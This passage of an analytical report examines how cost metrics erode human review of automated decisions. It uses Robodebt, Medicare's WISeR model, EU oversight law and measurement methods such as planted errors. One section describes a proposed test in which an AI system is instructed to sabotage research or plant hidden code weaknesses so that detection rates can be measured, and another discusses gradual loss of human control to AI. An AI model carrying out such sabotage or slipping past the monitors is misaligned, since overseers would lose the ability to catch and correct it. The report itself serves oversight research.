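If the claims office replaced design C with design B, its recorded spending would fall by $600,000 a year, but full cost would rise by the same amount. The change would be crowding out if the office made it because its metric left out the claimants' losses. If the office had counted every loss but wrongly believed that B made few errors, the change would be an ordinary mistake that a better metric would not have prevented.

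The argument that cost metrics have this effect rests on four premises:

1. The operator pays for review and records the cost at once.
2. Much of the loss that review prevents is rare, comes late or falls on other people.
3. The operator chooses its design on its own recorded figures.
4. Nothing else holds review up.

If all four are true, the operator keeps less review than full cost would justify. The size of the shortfall depends on the cases. As before, let *p* be the probability of an error, *d* the detection rate and *c* the cost of a review. Let *L* now be the full loss from an error and *K* the part the operator counts. The operator drops reviews that are worth having when

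*pdK* < *c* < *pdL*

If a review costs $30 and catches 75% of errors, an office that counts only $100 of a $400 loss will skip worthwhile reviews of claims with between a 10% and a 40% chance of error. C's flagged claims, at 20%, fall inside that range. The unflagged claims, at 1.25%, fall below it, so reviewing them would not be worthwhile even if the office counted the whole loss. An operator whose cases were all very safe or very risky could undercount losses and still review the right ones.

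### Benefits of review that reach the accounts

Human review has financial benefits as well as costs. A caseworker who stops an overpayment saves the office money, and managers can see that saving. Her corrections can also help engineers improve the software. In a competitive business, good human service may keep customers, which is one reason Klarna decided to invest in it again.

These benefits may protect only some reviews from being cut. In a hypothetical case, half of C's flagged claims are proposed payments and half are proposed refusals, with 20% of each wrong. The office counts the full $400 when it overpays and nothing when it wrongly refuses, so reviewing a proposed payment is worth $60 to the office and reviewing a proposed refusal is worth nothing. If it reviews only the proposed payments, unit cost falls from $8 to $5 a claim, but full cost rises from $16 to $19 because additional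 wrongful refusals raise the share of wrong decisions from 2% to 3.5%.

An office saves money when it wrongly refuses a benefit and nobody challenges the refusal. If managers count lower benefit spending as a success, each wrong refusal that a caseworker corrects makes their results worse, so they have a reason to avoid review even when it is free.

### Losses that return to the operator

Courts, insurers and customers can make an operator pay for harm to others. Insurance can turn a rare loss into a regular bill. If a contractor has a one in a thousand chance each year of losing a $50 million lawsuit, its average loss is $50,000 a year, and an insurer will normally charge more than that. The premium might be lower for a contractor with careful reviewers, provided the insurer can tell whether they review the work carefully or just sign it off.

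Liability can still leave most of the loss out. Of the $400 lost through a wrong decision, say $80 falls on the claims office, which has to redo the work, and $320 on the claimant. One claimant in four eventually makes the office pay her $320, on average five years later. At the 15% discount rate used earlier, that money counts for about half as much today, so the office counts

$80 + 25% × $320 × 50% = $120

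This is below the $200 at which C's reviewers pay for themselves. Three-quarters of the claimants would have to recover their losses for the office to count $200. At a discount rate of 3.5%, about 45% of them would be enough. Liability can therefore keep review in place only if many of the people harmed can recover their losses and managers care about costs several years away.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. The government adopted it in its 2015 budget, in a package meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, investigated it and reported in 2023.

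The Robodebt scheme compared the income that recipients had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total, so the software divided the total by 26. A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose her job and correctly report no income while on benefits for the second half. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the software would count A$13,000 as unreported income and calculate a debt she did not owe. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* found that averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results.

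Before the scheme, staff investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt sent the recipient a letter and left her to explain the difference, sometimes for work she had done years earlier. If she did not reply or could not find her payslips, the software could average her income and raise the debt without anyone checking it. The department went from about 20,000 of these investigations a year to about 20,000 a week. Because the budget relied on savings from the debts, a check that cancelled one would have taken staff time and moved the department further from its target.

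According to AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*, the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019.

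A court case that year established that such debts were unlawful. The government then agreed to a settlement worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, with A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

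Robodebt only partly supports the premise about uncounted losses. The losses fell on other people, and the government bore them only years after it had booked the savings. But they were neither rare nor hidden. Recipients complained from early on, and the government could have counted the losses but did not.

The savings target was not the only cause either. The commissioner criticised how far public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings", but a summary of her preface by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also lists a lack of interest in whether the scheme was legal, a rushed launch, little thought for the people affected, and dishonesty and collusion to conceal that it had no legal basis. The summary adds that bodies meant to act as checks, including the ombudsman's office, were ineffective. A metric that counted recipients' losses would have made the scheme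 look worse, but officials willing to conceal legal problems might have concealed those losses too.

The case also shows that the kind of review matters. If staff had checked each debt by repeating the averaging, they would have confirmed the same wrong answer. The valuable check was to obtain pay records for each fortnight.

### Managers, rules and Medicare's WISeR model

Two objections remain. Managers can consider things their figures don't record, although British officials often relied on the benefit-cost ratio. Laws and professional rules can also keep people in their roles even when removing them would improve the figures. Europe's two-pilot requirement, for example, has so far kept a second pilot in airliner cockpits.

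The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a Medicare programme that began in January 2026, tests both objections. Medicare is the US federal health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Its traditional form seldom required prior authorization, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. WISeR now requires it for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, in six states. If a doctor does not ask first, the claim is reviewed before payment instead.

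The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, hired one technology company per state to handle the requests and encouraged the companies to use AI. Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), each company receives a percentage of the spending it averts. Averted spending is the number of requests that never led to a paid claim, multiplied by the average payment for that service, minus the share that Medicare would have refused anyway. The company's percentage can be as high as 20, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

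For a $2,000 treatment that Medicare used to refuse 3% of the time, the company would earn up to $2,000 × 97% × 20% = $388 for denying it and nothing for approving it. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), by the health-policy research group KFF, reports concern among policymakers that this encourages companies to deny as much care as possible.

CMS added several safeguards, which CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes:

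- A licensed clinician must review every denial.
- Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The company bears the cost of handling each resubmission but gets only one payment.
- A company loses its payment if the doctor or patient wins an appeal.
- CMS audits decisions, lowers the pay of companies that are slow or inaccurate, and can end a company's participation.

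The rule on clinicians covers only denials, so software can approve a request by itself. Requiring a clinician for denials is sensible because those are the decisions the companies have a financial reason to get wrong.

How well the other safeguards work depends on their size. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that low quality scores reduce a company's pay by only 5–10%, according to CMS records that EFF obtained through a lawsuit. In an invented example, a company's software proposes 1,000 denials of a $2,000 treatment, and 200 of them are wrong. Its clinicians can sign them quickly and catch no errors, or review them more carefully for an extra $30 each and catch 150. Doctors later get 30% of the remaining wrong denials overturned. Quick review also cuts the company's pay by 10%.

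| | Quick review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Denials issued | 1,000 | 850 |
| Denials overturned later | 60 | 15 |
| Denials that earn a payment | 940 | 835 |
| Payment for each | $349 | $388 |
| Total payment | $328,000 | $324,000 |
| Extra cost of careful review | – | $30,000 |
| Left for the company | $328,000 | $294,000 |
| Wrong denials that stand | 140 | 35 |

Both versions comply with the rule that a clinician must review every denial. Quick review leaves the company $34,000 better off and causes 105 more lasting errors. Without the quality adjustment, which cuts the company's pay, the financial advantage of quick review would be about $71,000, so the adjustment removes about half of the incentive. A pay cut of about 20% would remove nearly all of it. The risk of losing the contract might do the same if the company thought CMS would notice.

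CMS did look at more than savings. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies in the first three months. CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days, although the limit was three. It questioned the pattern of denials by Virtix, the company for Washington state, and threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, if it missed deadlines for fixing its online portal. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start.

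Financial incentives alone do not explain Innovaccer's case. Shortly before the launch, the company warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, according to records released to EFF. Innovaccer dropped the checks because of a deadline, against its own financial interest, since it earns nothing from approvals.

Other evidence is more worrying. The same records show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that Virtix denied more than it approved. In CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, a radiologist said he had documented four times that his patient had no numbness, then received a denial that cited numbness. Any clinician who reviewed that denial missed the error. But nobody can estimate an error rate from individual complaints, and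 a high denial rate might be right if doctors were requesting a lot of unsuitable treatment.

The companies' accounts also leave out some of the costs. When a doctor appeals against a refused claim, the government pays separate contractors to hear the case, and patients bear the consequences of waiting.

The first study of WISeR compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the program's launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0% relative to the baseline, and the other listed services by 19.5%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no real drop, according to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*, so WISeR probably caused the declines. The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the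 first quarter to 9% in the second, perhaps because early confusion had delayed some treatment.

The study could not determine whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, and WISeR's effect on full cost depends on the answer. It also did not measure how well the clinicians reviewed denials. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* argue that busy clinicians often defer to AI, so the review requirement may not protect patients. Their concern is reasonable, especially after the allegations about Cigna, but it has not yet been confirmed for WISeR. So far the programme shows that a rule can keep review in place when a metric works against it, but not whether that review catches errors.

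### When reviewers catch little

Even if all four premises hold, less review may do no harm. If each error costs $400, the reviewers of C's flagged claims are worth their cost only if they catch at least 37.5% of the errors. In the experiment with silent defects in a coding agent's work, participants fixed 39%. An operator whose reviewers did slightly worse, catching less than 37.5%, would lower its full cost by dropping them, even if it did so for the wrong reason. It could then improve oversight by spending some of the savings on weekly samples or a better appeals process.

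This objection is strong where people are bad at the task however much time they have, but weaker where cost-cutting made them bad at it. The claims office could reach B by first hurrying its reviewers until a review costs $15 and catches 15% of the errors, then abolishing reviews because each one prevents an average loss of only $12.

| | Unit cost | Wrong decisions | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
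| Careful review | $8 | 2% | $16.00 |
| Very hurried review | $5 | 4.4% | $22.60 |
| No review | $2 | 5% | $22.00 |

The last step lowers full cost by 60 cents a claim, so it looks justified on its own, but the two steps together raise full cost by $6. To find out whether cost metrics have crowded out review, someone has to compare the new design with the best review the office could have had, rather than the poor review it had just before.

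### Gradual erosion

Oversight often shrinks through a series of small decisions. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen gave the best-known account of how this happens in a 1997 paper, "Risk management in a dynamic society". He pictured an organisation's way of working as a point that moves inside three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if the point crosses the first, gives its staff more work than they can accept if it crosses the second, and has an accident if it crosses the third.

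People constantly try slightly different ways of doing their jobs, so the system's operating point is always moving. Managers who want lower costs push it away from bankruptcy, and staff who want less effort push it away from overload. Both tend to push it towards the accident boundary. People can see costs and workload every day, but the accident boundary is often invisible until they cross it. The boundary is especially hard to see in systems with several layers of protection, because removing one layer usually has no immediate effect.

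One of Rasmussen's examples was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the loading and the timetable. Each could improve their own part without seeing how little safety margin was left in the whole system.

The claims office could drift in this way if a supervisor ended review of one risk group of flagged claims each year, starting with the lowest-risk group. Each group contains 5,000 claims.

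| Flagged claims still reviewed | Recorded saving from this step | Loss from extra errors | Full cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | – | – | $16.00 |
| 15,000 | $150,000 | $60,000 | $15.10 |
| 10,000 | $150,000 | $180,000 | $15.40 |
| 5,000 | $150,000 | $360,000 | $17.50 |
| 0 | $150,000 | $600,000 | $22.00 |

The first cut is an improvement. Every later cut does more harm than good, but the recorded saving is $150,000 each time, so the supervisor has no warning that anything has changed. Her early success may make her more confident about the next cut.

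Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, described the same pressure from the worker's point of view. In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), he argued that people and organisations constantly trade thoroughness for efficiency because they never have enough time and information for both. They rely on shortcuts such as "it looks fine" or "someone else will check it later". For example, a caseworker might skip the payslips because she assumes the software has read them, while the software's designers might accept a weak payslip reader because they assume a caseworker will look.

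Hollnagel regarded these shortcuts as how people get their work done, not as failures, and they usually succeed. This makes erosion harder to stop, because a manager who investigates only errors will learn that the reviewer took a shortcut, but not that she takes the same one every day with good results. He also noted that being thorough now can make people more efficient later. A caseworker who spends an hour tracing one odd refusal to a faulty payslip reader may save hundreds of reviews.

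Both accounts are easy to apply after an accident and hard to disprove. An accident is taken to show that the organisation drifted to the boundary, while an organisation without one may not have reached it yet. Rasmussen's model is testable only if it predicts something measurable, for example that reviewers under cost pressure will spend less time on each case and catch fewer planted errors each year. Steady detection rates over many years of falling costs would count against the model.

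Airlines have competed hard on price for decades while fatal accidents have become rarer, so cost pressure does not always reduce safety. Rasmussen could reply that regulators and investigators push in the other direction, which his model allows, but the model would then need a way to predict which pressure will be stronger. Evidence from the software company that set out to double its merged pull requests is mixed. Human review became less common, which is consistent with drift, but measures of quality stayed mostly steady.

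Evidence that organisations can regularly become faster and more thorough at the same time would count against Hollnagel's trade-off. MASAI comes close to an example, since radiologists did fewer readings and found more cancers, but new technology made that possible. The trade-off may still hold when tools and staff stay the same, and a hospital could gradually use the improvement to cut readings even further.

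### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the idea of erosion from single organisations to whole societies. It argues that incremental progress in AI could cause people to permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover by hostile machines.

The argument holds that institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, but also because they have always needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People who are needed can strike, quit, refuse an order or move away. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, firms and states that replace people gain an advantage over those that do not. Competition then spreads the change even if most decision-makers dislike it.

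The effects may also reinforce each other. Firms that no longer depend on workers can use their money to influence laws, and a government that no longer depends on taxes from wages has less reason to resist that influence. The paper concludes that preventing this would take major research, regulation and international coordination.

Kulveit and colleagues make a much broader claim than that cost metrics crowd out review. In the narrower argument, a law or a court can stop an operator from cutting too much review. Kulveit and colleagues argue that legislatures and courts face the same pressure. If courts used AI to decide most cases, and legislators relied on it to draft and assess laws, fewer people would be in a position to insist that a claims office keep its reviewers.

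The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines this scenario alongside a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is fair to question, because building AI requires investment, electricity, chips and political permission. Mass unemployment or a loss of public control might lead to unrest, a financial crisis or strict new laws, any of which could slow AI development before people had lost the power to respond.

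People might also keep control without doing the work. Shareholders already direct companies they could not run themselves, and voters could use AI advisers to follow what their government does. That control would depend on legal rights remaining effective when the people who hold them have little economic power. Some states that live off oil largely ignore their citizens, but there are counterexamples such as Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

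Evidence of crowding out in single organisations gives the wider claim only limited support. Under Robodebt, a government removed human checks and ignored the people it harmed, but officials did this with simple software and under political pressure, not because competition with other states forced them to. Complaints, legal challenges and a court ruling stopped the scheme, although that took four years.

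## Ways of measuring and requiring human oversight

Cost metrics displace human review only if all four premises of the argument hold, so a remedy can work by making any one of them false.

### A limit on errors

Suppose the government that funds the claims office allows at most 3% of the office's decisions to be wrong. C is again the cheapest design allowed, and its reviewers cannot hurry, because hurrying would raise the error rate to 3.8%. The limit makes the fourth premise false, because something other than cost now keeps review from being cut. The office can keep minimising unit cost, and nobody has to put a price on a claimant's loss or decide how many reviewers to employ.

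However, the limit requires only enough review to keep the error rate at 3%. Design C gets 2% of decisions wrong, so the office could review about 13,300 randomly chosen flagged claims instead of all 20,000 and still meet the limit. Unit cost would fall from $8 to $6, but at $400 per error the full cost would rise from $16 to $18. A limit of 2% would prevent this, but whoever set it would first have to know that the office could achieve 2% at a reasonable cost.

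Someone also has to measure how many decisions are wrong. Suppose an independent auditor redoes 1,000 randomly chosen claims a year, at $30 each, and fails the office if more than 30 are wrong. The audit adds 30 cents to the cost of each of the year's 100,000 claims. Design C would pass about 99% of the time with careful review, but only about 10% of the time with hurried review. An office with an error rate of exactly 3% would fail nearly half the time, which gives managers a reason to stay below the limit.

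The office can meet the limit without making fewer errors by changing what it counts as a decision. If it counted 70,000 error-free address changes a year, B's 5,000 errors would be only 2.9% of the total. An auditor can also repeat the mistake that caused an error. Robodebt staff would have done this if they had checked each debt with the same averaging that produced it. Because the limit applies to the average error rate, it also allows most of the errors to fall on one group, such as people with irregular pay. An audit of 1,000 claims is also too small to reveal much about very rare harms, such as a claimant losing her home.

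### Charging the operator for errors

Liability, compensation and payment terms address the second premise by making losses count in the operator's own figures. Lawsuits do this slowly and only for people who sue, while a contract can use the audit to do it within a year.

Suppose a contractor runs the software, and the office charges the contractor for each wrong decision the auditor finds. The audit covers one claim in a hundred, so a charge of $400 per error found averages only $4 per error made. For each error to cost the contractor $400 on average, the office has to charge $40,000 per error found.

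| Per year | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Errors the audit finds, on average | 50 | 20 |
| Total cost with a $400 charge | $220,000 | $808,000 |
| Total cost with a $40,000 charge | $2,200,000 | $1,600,000 |

The small charge leaves B far cheaper than C, but the large one makes C cheaper. Similarly, the payment cuts for low quality in Medicare's WISeR model may be too small to make careful review financially worthwhile.

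Large charges make the contractor's income less predictable. Under C, the audit could easily find 25 errors instead of 20 by chance, which would cost the contractor another $200,000. A contractor that dislikes risk would ask for a higher price to compensate. Auditing 10,000 claims and charging $4,000 per error would reduce the typical random variation in the contractor's income by about two-thirds, but the audit would cost $300,000 a year instead of $30,000.

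A contractor with few assets can avoid the charges by going bankrupt, and any operator may be able to blame somebody else, commonly the company that built the software. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, rejects that excuse in guidelines issued in October 2026. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that banks and insurers remain accountable for AI in their services even if another company developed or operates it. This makes a bank answerable to its regulator, but it doesn't by itself make the bank count customers' losses in its own accounts.

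The penalty could also fall on the reviewer, but if the office disciplined caseworkers for missed errors while managers kept cutting the time for each claim, it would be punishing people who could not fix the problem. A charge changes the design only if it reaches the people who choose the design. This is also difficult in public agencies, where taxpayers usually pay the compensation and the managers responsible may have moved on.

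### Planted errors

The third premise is that operators choose designs based on the metrics they record, so another remedy is to add a metric for how well human oversight works.

The most direct way to measure how well human reviewers catch a system's errors is to plant some. An office that processes claims can add claims with deliberately wrong decisions to the reviewers' queue and count how many the reviewers correct. Similarly, airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags and record whether the screener notices.

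If reviewers catch a share *d* of *n* planted errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*d*(1 − *d*) / *n*)

With 200 planted cases and a detection rate of 75%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 69% and 81%. Reviewing the planted cases costs $6,000, or 1% of what C spends on review. The test could easily distinguish careful review from hurried review, which catches 30%. It would be a poor way to rank individual caseworkers, because if ten of them each received 20 planted cases, the margin for each would be 19 points.

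Planted errors also let the office use its other records to estimate how many real flagged claims were wrong to begin with. If reviewers change 15% of these claims and catch 75% of errors, then about 15% ÷ 75% = 20% were wrong. This assumes that reviewers seldom change a correct decision, which the office can check by having somebody redo a sample of their changes.

An office that wants a good score can plant obvious errors or tell reviewers when the test will happen. Even an honest office can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, so a high score is weak evidence that reviewers would catch an unforeseen one, such as the software misreading a new payslip format. Where real errors are rare, frequent planted ones could also make reviewers more alert than they would be without the test, which helps claimants only while the planting continues. If a reviewer misses a planted refusal,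 the office must catch it before the letter goes out.

### Override rates and time per case

Most offices can already record how often reviewers change a decision and how long each review takes. Collecting these figures costs almost nothing, but both mislead when managers use them without other measures.

The override rate falls when the software improves, but also when reviewers miss more of its errors. The number of disengagements in a test car has the same problem. Setting a target for the override rate makes it even less reliable as a measure, because a caseworker can raise it by changing correct decisions or lower it by approving everything.

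A very short time per case can show that a review is only nominal, as the reported average of 1.2 seconds did at Cigna. A long time is much weaker evidence that a review was careful. If the claims office required ten minutes per claim, a caseworker could meet the requirement by leaving the file open. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose software that tracks how researchers at AI companies divide their time, including time spent reviewing AI output. They caution that time is an imperfect guide to quality and does not capture mental effort.

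Comparing reviewed work with unreviewed work can also mislead. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies randomly select AI-generated outputs, record what review each one had, and track the defects that come to light later. If the claims office did this, it would find that 5% of reviewed decisions were wrong and only 1.25% of the others. Review would seem to do harm, but the reviewed decisions have more errors because the software flags difficult claims. To measure the benefit of review, the office could randomly divert a few hundred flagged claims to a separate team, which would redo them before the letters went out. About 20% of the software's decisions on these claims would be wrong, compared with 5% after ordinary review.

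### Choosing a set of metrics

Each of these measures misses something, so an organisation needs several different kinds. Cummings, Pina and Donmez (2008), in *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, sort the metrics for teams of people and autonomous machines into five classes and recommend using at least one from each. The last column gives examples for the claims office.

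| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mission effectiveness | How well the team achieves its goals | Share of claims decided correctly |
| Automation behaviour efficiency | The machine's actions and decisions | Share of its errors that the software flags |
| Human behaviour efficiency | People's actions and decisions | Detection rate for planted errors |
| Human behaviour precursors | Attitudes and mental states that drive behaviour | Caseworkers' fatigue and trust in the software |
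| Collaboration | How people and machines work together | Time to pass a fault from one caseworker to the others |

The three MIT researchers then checked their own past experiments against this list. They had measured reaction times and decision accuracy fairly consistently, but neglected collaboration and how people divided their attention. They had also collected many measures that rose and fell together. A manager who tracks claims per hour, claims per day and cost per claim makes the same mistake, because the three figures contain little more information than one. The researchers concluded that they, like others, had favored popular metrics that were easy to collect.

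*Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics*, a companion paper by Pina, Cummings and Donmez (2008), offers criteria for judging a single metric. They include construct validity, meaning whether the metric measures what it is supposed to, and the efficiency of the measuring technique. These two can conflict. An override rate takes almost no work to collect but is a poor measure of detection, while planting errors is a more valid measure that takes more work.

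Amy Pritchett, So Young Kim and Karen Feigh proposed metrics for function allocation in 2014, with aircraft cockpits in mind. One metric concerns mismatches between authority and responsibility, where a machine carries out a function but a person remains accountable for the result. Every mismatch creates monitoring work for that person, which a simple count of automated functions would miss. Review by signature would do badly on this metric because the caseworkers answer for decisions that the software has in effect already made.

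### Oversight of automated AI research

AI companies increasingly use AI to write code and run experiments, and their researchers may not be able to keep up. Chan and colleagues distinguish oversight demand, which is how much oversight the research needs, from oversight capacity, which is the expertise, working time and tools available for it. A company with this capacity may still skip reviews to save money or time, so Chan and colleagues focus on the gap between demand and the oversight that people actually achieve.

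Automation could widen the gap between the demand for oversight and the capacity to provide it, by producing more work to check while leaving fewer researchers who know the code in detail. At the software company that doubled its merged pull requests, demand outgrew capacity. Automation could also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave extensive logs and could take over some of the checking.

The paper proposes 14 metrics for AI research, several of which concern oversight. In one test, similar to planting errors, a company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert a hidden weakness into code in an isolated copy of its research environment, then records what percentage of these actions its oversight detects. The result does not show whether the system would attempt sabotage without instructions, and an isolated test may be unrealistic. The paper's suggestions for measuring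 the demand for oversight include counting real incidents of subversion and listing what AI systems may do without human approval.

This is a proposal, not a set of results. Companies also have reasons to keep the most useful figures private, since high defect rates or frequent incidents would look bad. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments develop confidential reporting for some of these figures, possibly published only as industry totals. Otherwise a company could defeat the purpose of reporting by releasing only the metrics on which it does well.

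### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

A law that requires oversight attacks the fourth premise directly. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

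- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

The oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the operator acts on it. EU or national law can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum from this rule by treating double confirmation as disproportionate.

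Operators do not have to comply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including decisions on public benefits, and the later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

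Except in its rule on identification, Article 14 does not specify how many cases a person must examine or what share of errors reviewers should catch. Another article requires operators to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Still, a claims office could buy software with a clear display and an override button, train its caseworkers, and then give them too many claims to have time to use the display or the button.

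An inspector might have trouble proving a breach of an oversight requirement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests do not easily fit a requirement for effective oversight, which includes conditions such as staff remaining aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system (automation bias). A test with planted errors would be better evidence than a training certificate, because it shows whether staff resist wrong suggestions, not just whether somebody told them about the bias.

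### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions rather than requiring human oversight. Article 22 applies to decisions that seriously affect a person and are "based solely on automated processing". Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that this qualification has long been a concern. An operator might try to avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything.

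In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered the role of SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and supplies the scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision, rather than just preparation for a bank's decision, if the bank "draws strongly" on it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, this conclusion rested on a factual finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

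The court also warned, in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that counting only the bank's final step as the decision would leave a gap in legal protection. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

The SCHUFA ruling depended on how much the score determined the outcome, not on whether a person took part. The same reasoning might apply to a benefits office whose caseworkers sign nearly every refusal the software proposes, but the ruling does not settle this because SCHUFA involved two separate companies. Frequent agreement is also ambiguous evidence that the software determines the outcome, since careful reviewers would rarely disagree with software that was rarely wrong.

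The main way to avoid Article 22 is to use one of its exceptions. Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA* lists three: decisions that are necessary for a contract, decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. A government that wanted design B could therefore pass a law to permit it, and the safeguards in that law would determine how much human review remained.

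### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in a 2022 paper that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. People often cannot correct the systems they oversee, so the requirement makes faulty systems seem legitimate. It also lets agencies and vendors blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green proposed instead that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that people can oversee it, before relying on their oversight.

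Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) accept much of this criticism in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* but consider the evidence mixed. In some studies operators found errors in automated systems, and better design can help. For instance, software can propose a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the software acts alone, and otherwise a person picks from the set. In some tasks, restricting people's choices this way made the combined decisions of person and software more accurate.

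They also propose that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. A caseworker has the power if she can reverse a refusal, and enough knowledge if she can see the payslips. Control over her own actions includes being able to stay attentive, which a dull or overloaded job can prevent. A bonus for each claim finished would threaten her intention to do the job properly. A cost metric can therefore leave a caseworker with formal power over every decision while removing the other three conditions.

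Green's objection is strong against a rule that requires only a person's involvement. Reviewers can satisfy such a rule by just signing off, which lets managers claim that a person checked every flagged decision. The objection is weaker against a rule that also requires a minimum detection rate, since an office whose reviewers caught nothing would fail. The office could gather the advance evidence Green proposes by planting errors during a trial before it signs a contract. But repealing oversight rules without replacing them would make the fourth premise true again, and only the operator's own figures would be left to sustain review.

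### Designing the overseer's job

If overseers need attention and motivation, better job design is part of the remedy. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline answers or the system's known weaknesses. They also wanted a clear role, insight into how the system reached its decisions, a way to contribute meaningfully, and contact with colleagues.

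The participants then designed better interfaces on paper. A later study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), tried some changes in a real job. It followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors found the work repetitive, felt cut off from the students and each other, and could not tell whether their feedback made any difference.

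In the final weeks, the researchers introduced six changes to the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing examples gave them a sense of community. But the tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered. The course had used their feedback to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to establish its quality first, and changes to the interface could not affect that.

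The findings come from eight tutors on one course and may not carry over to other work. Both studies also concentrated on how people experience oversight, and a happier reviewer might still miss the same errors. But there is some reason to expect feedback to help reviewers catch errors too, since programmers overseeing a coding agent fixed more silent defects after learning how their earlier solutions had performed. In the claims office, telling caseworkers which planted errors they had missed would provide such feedback at almost no extra cost.

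### Singapore's risk-based guidance

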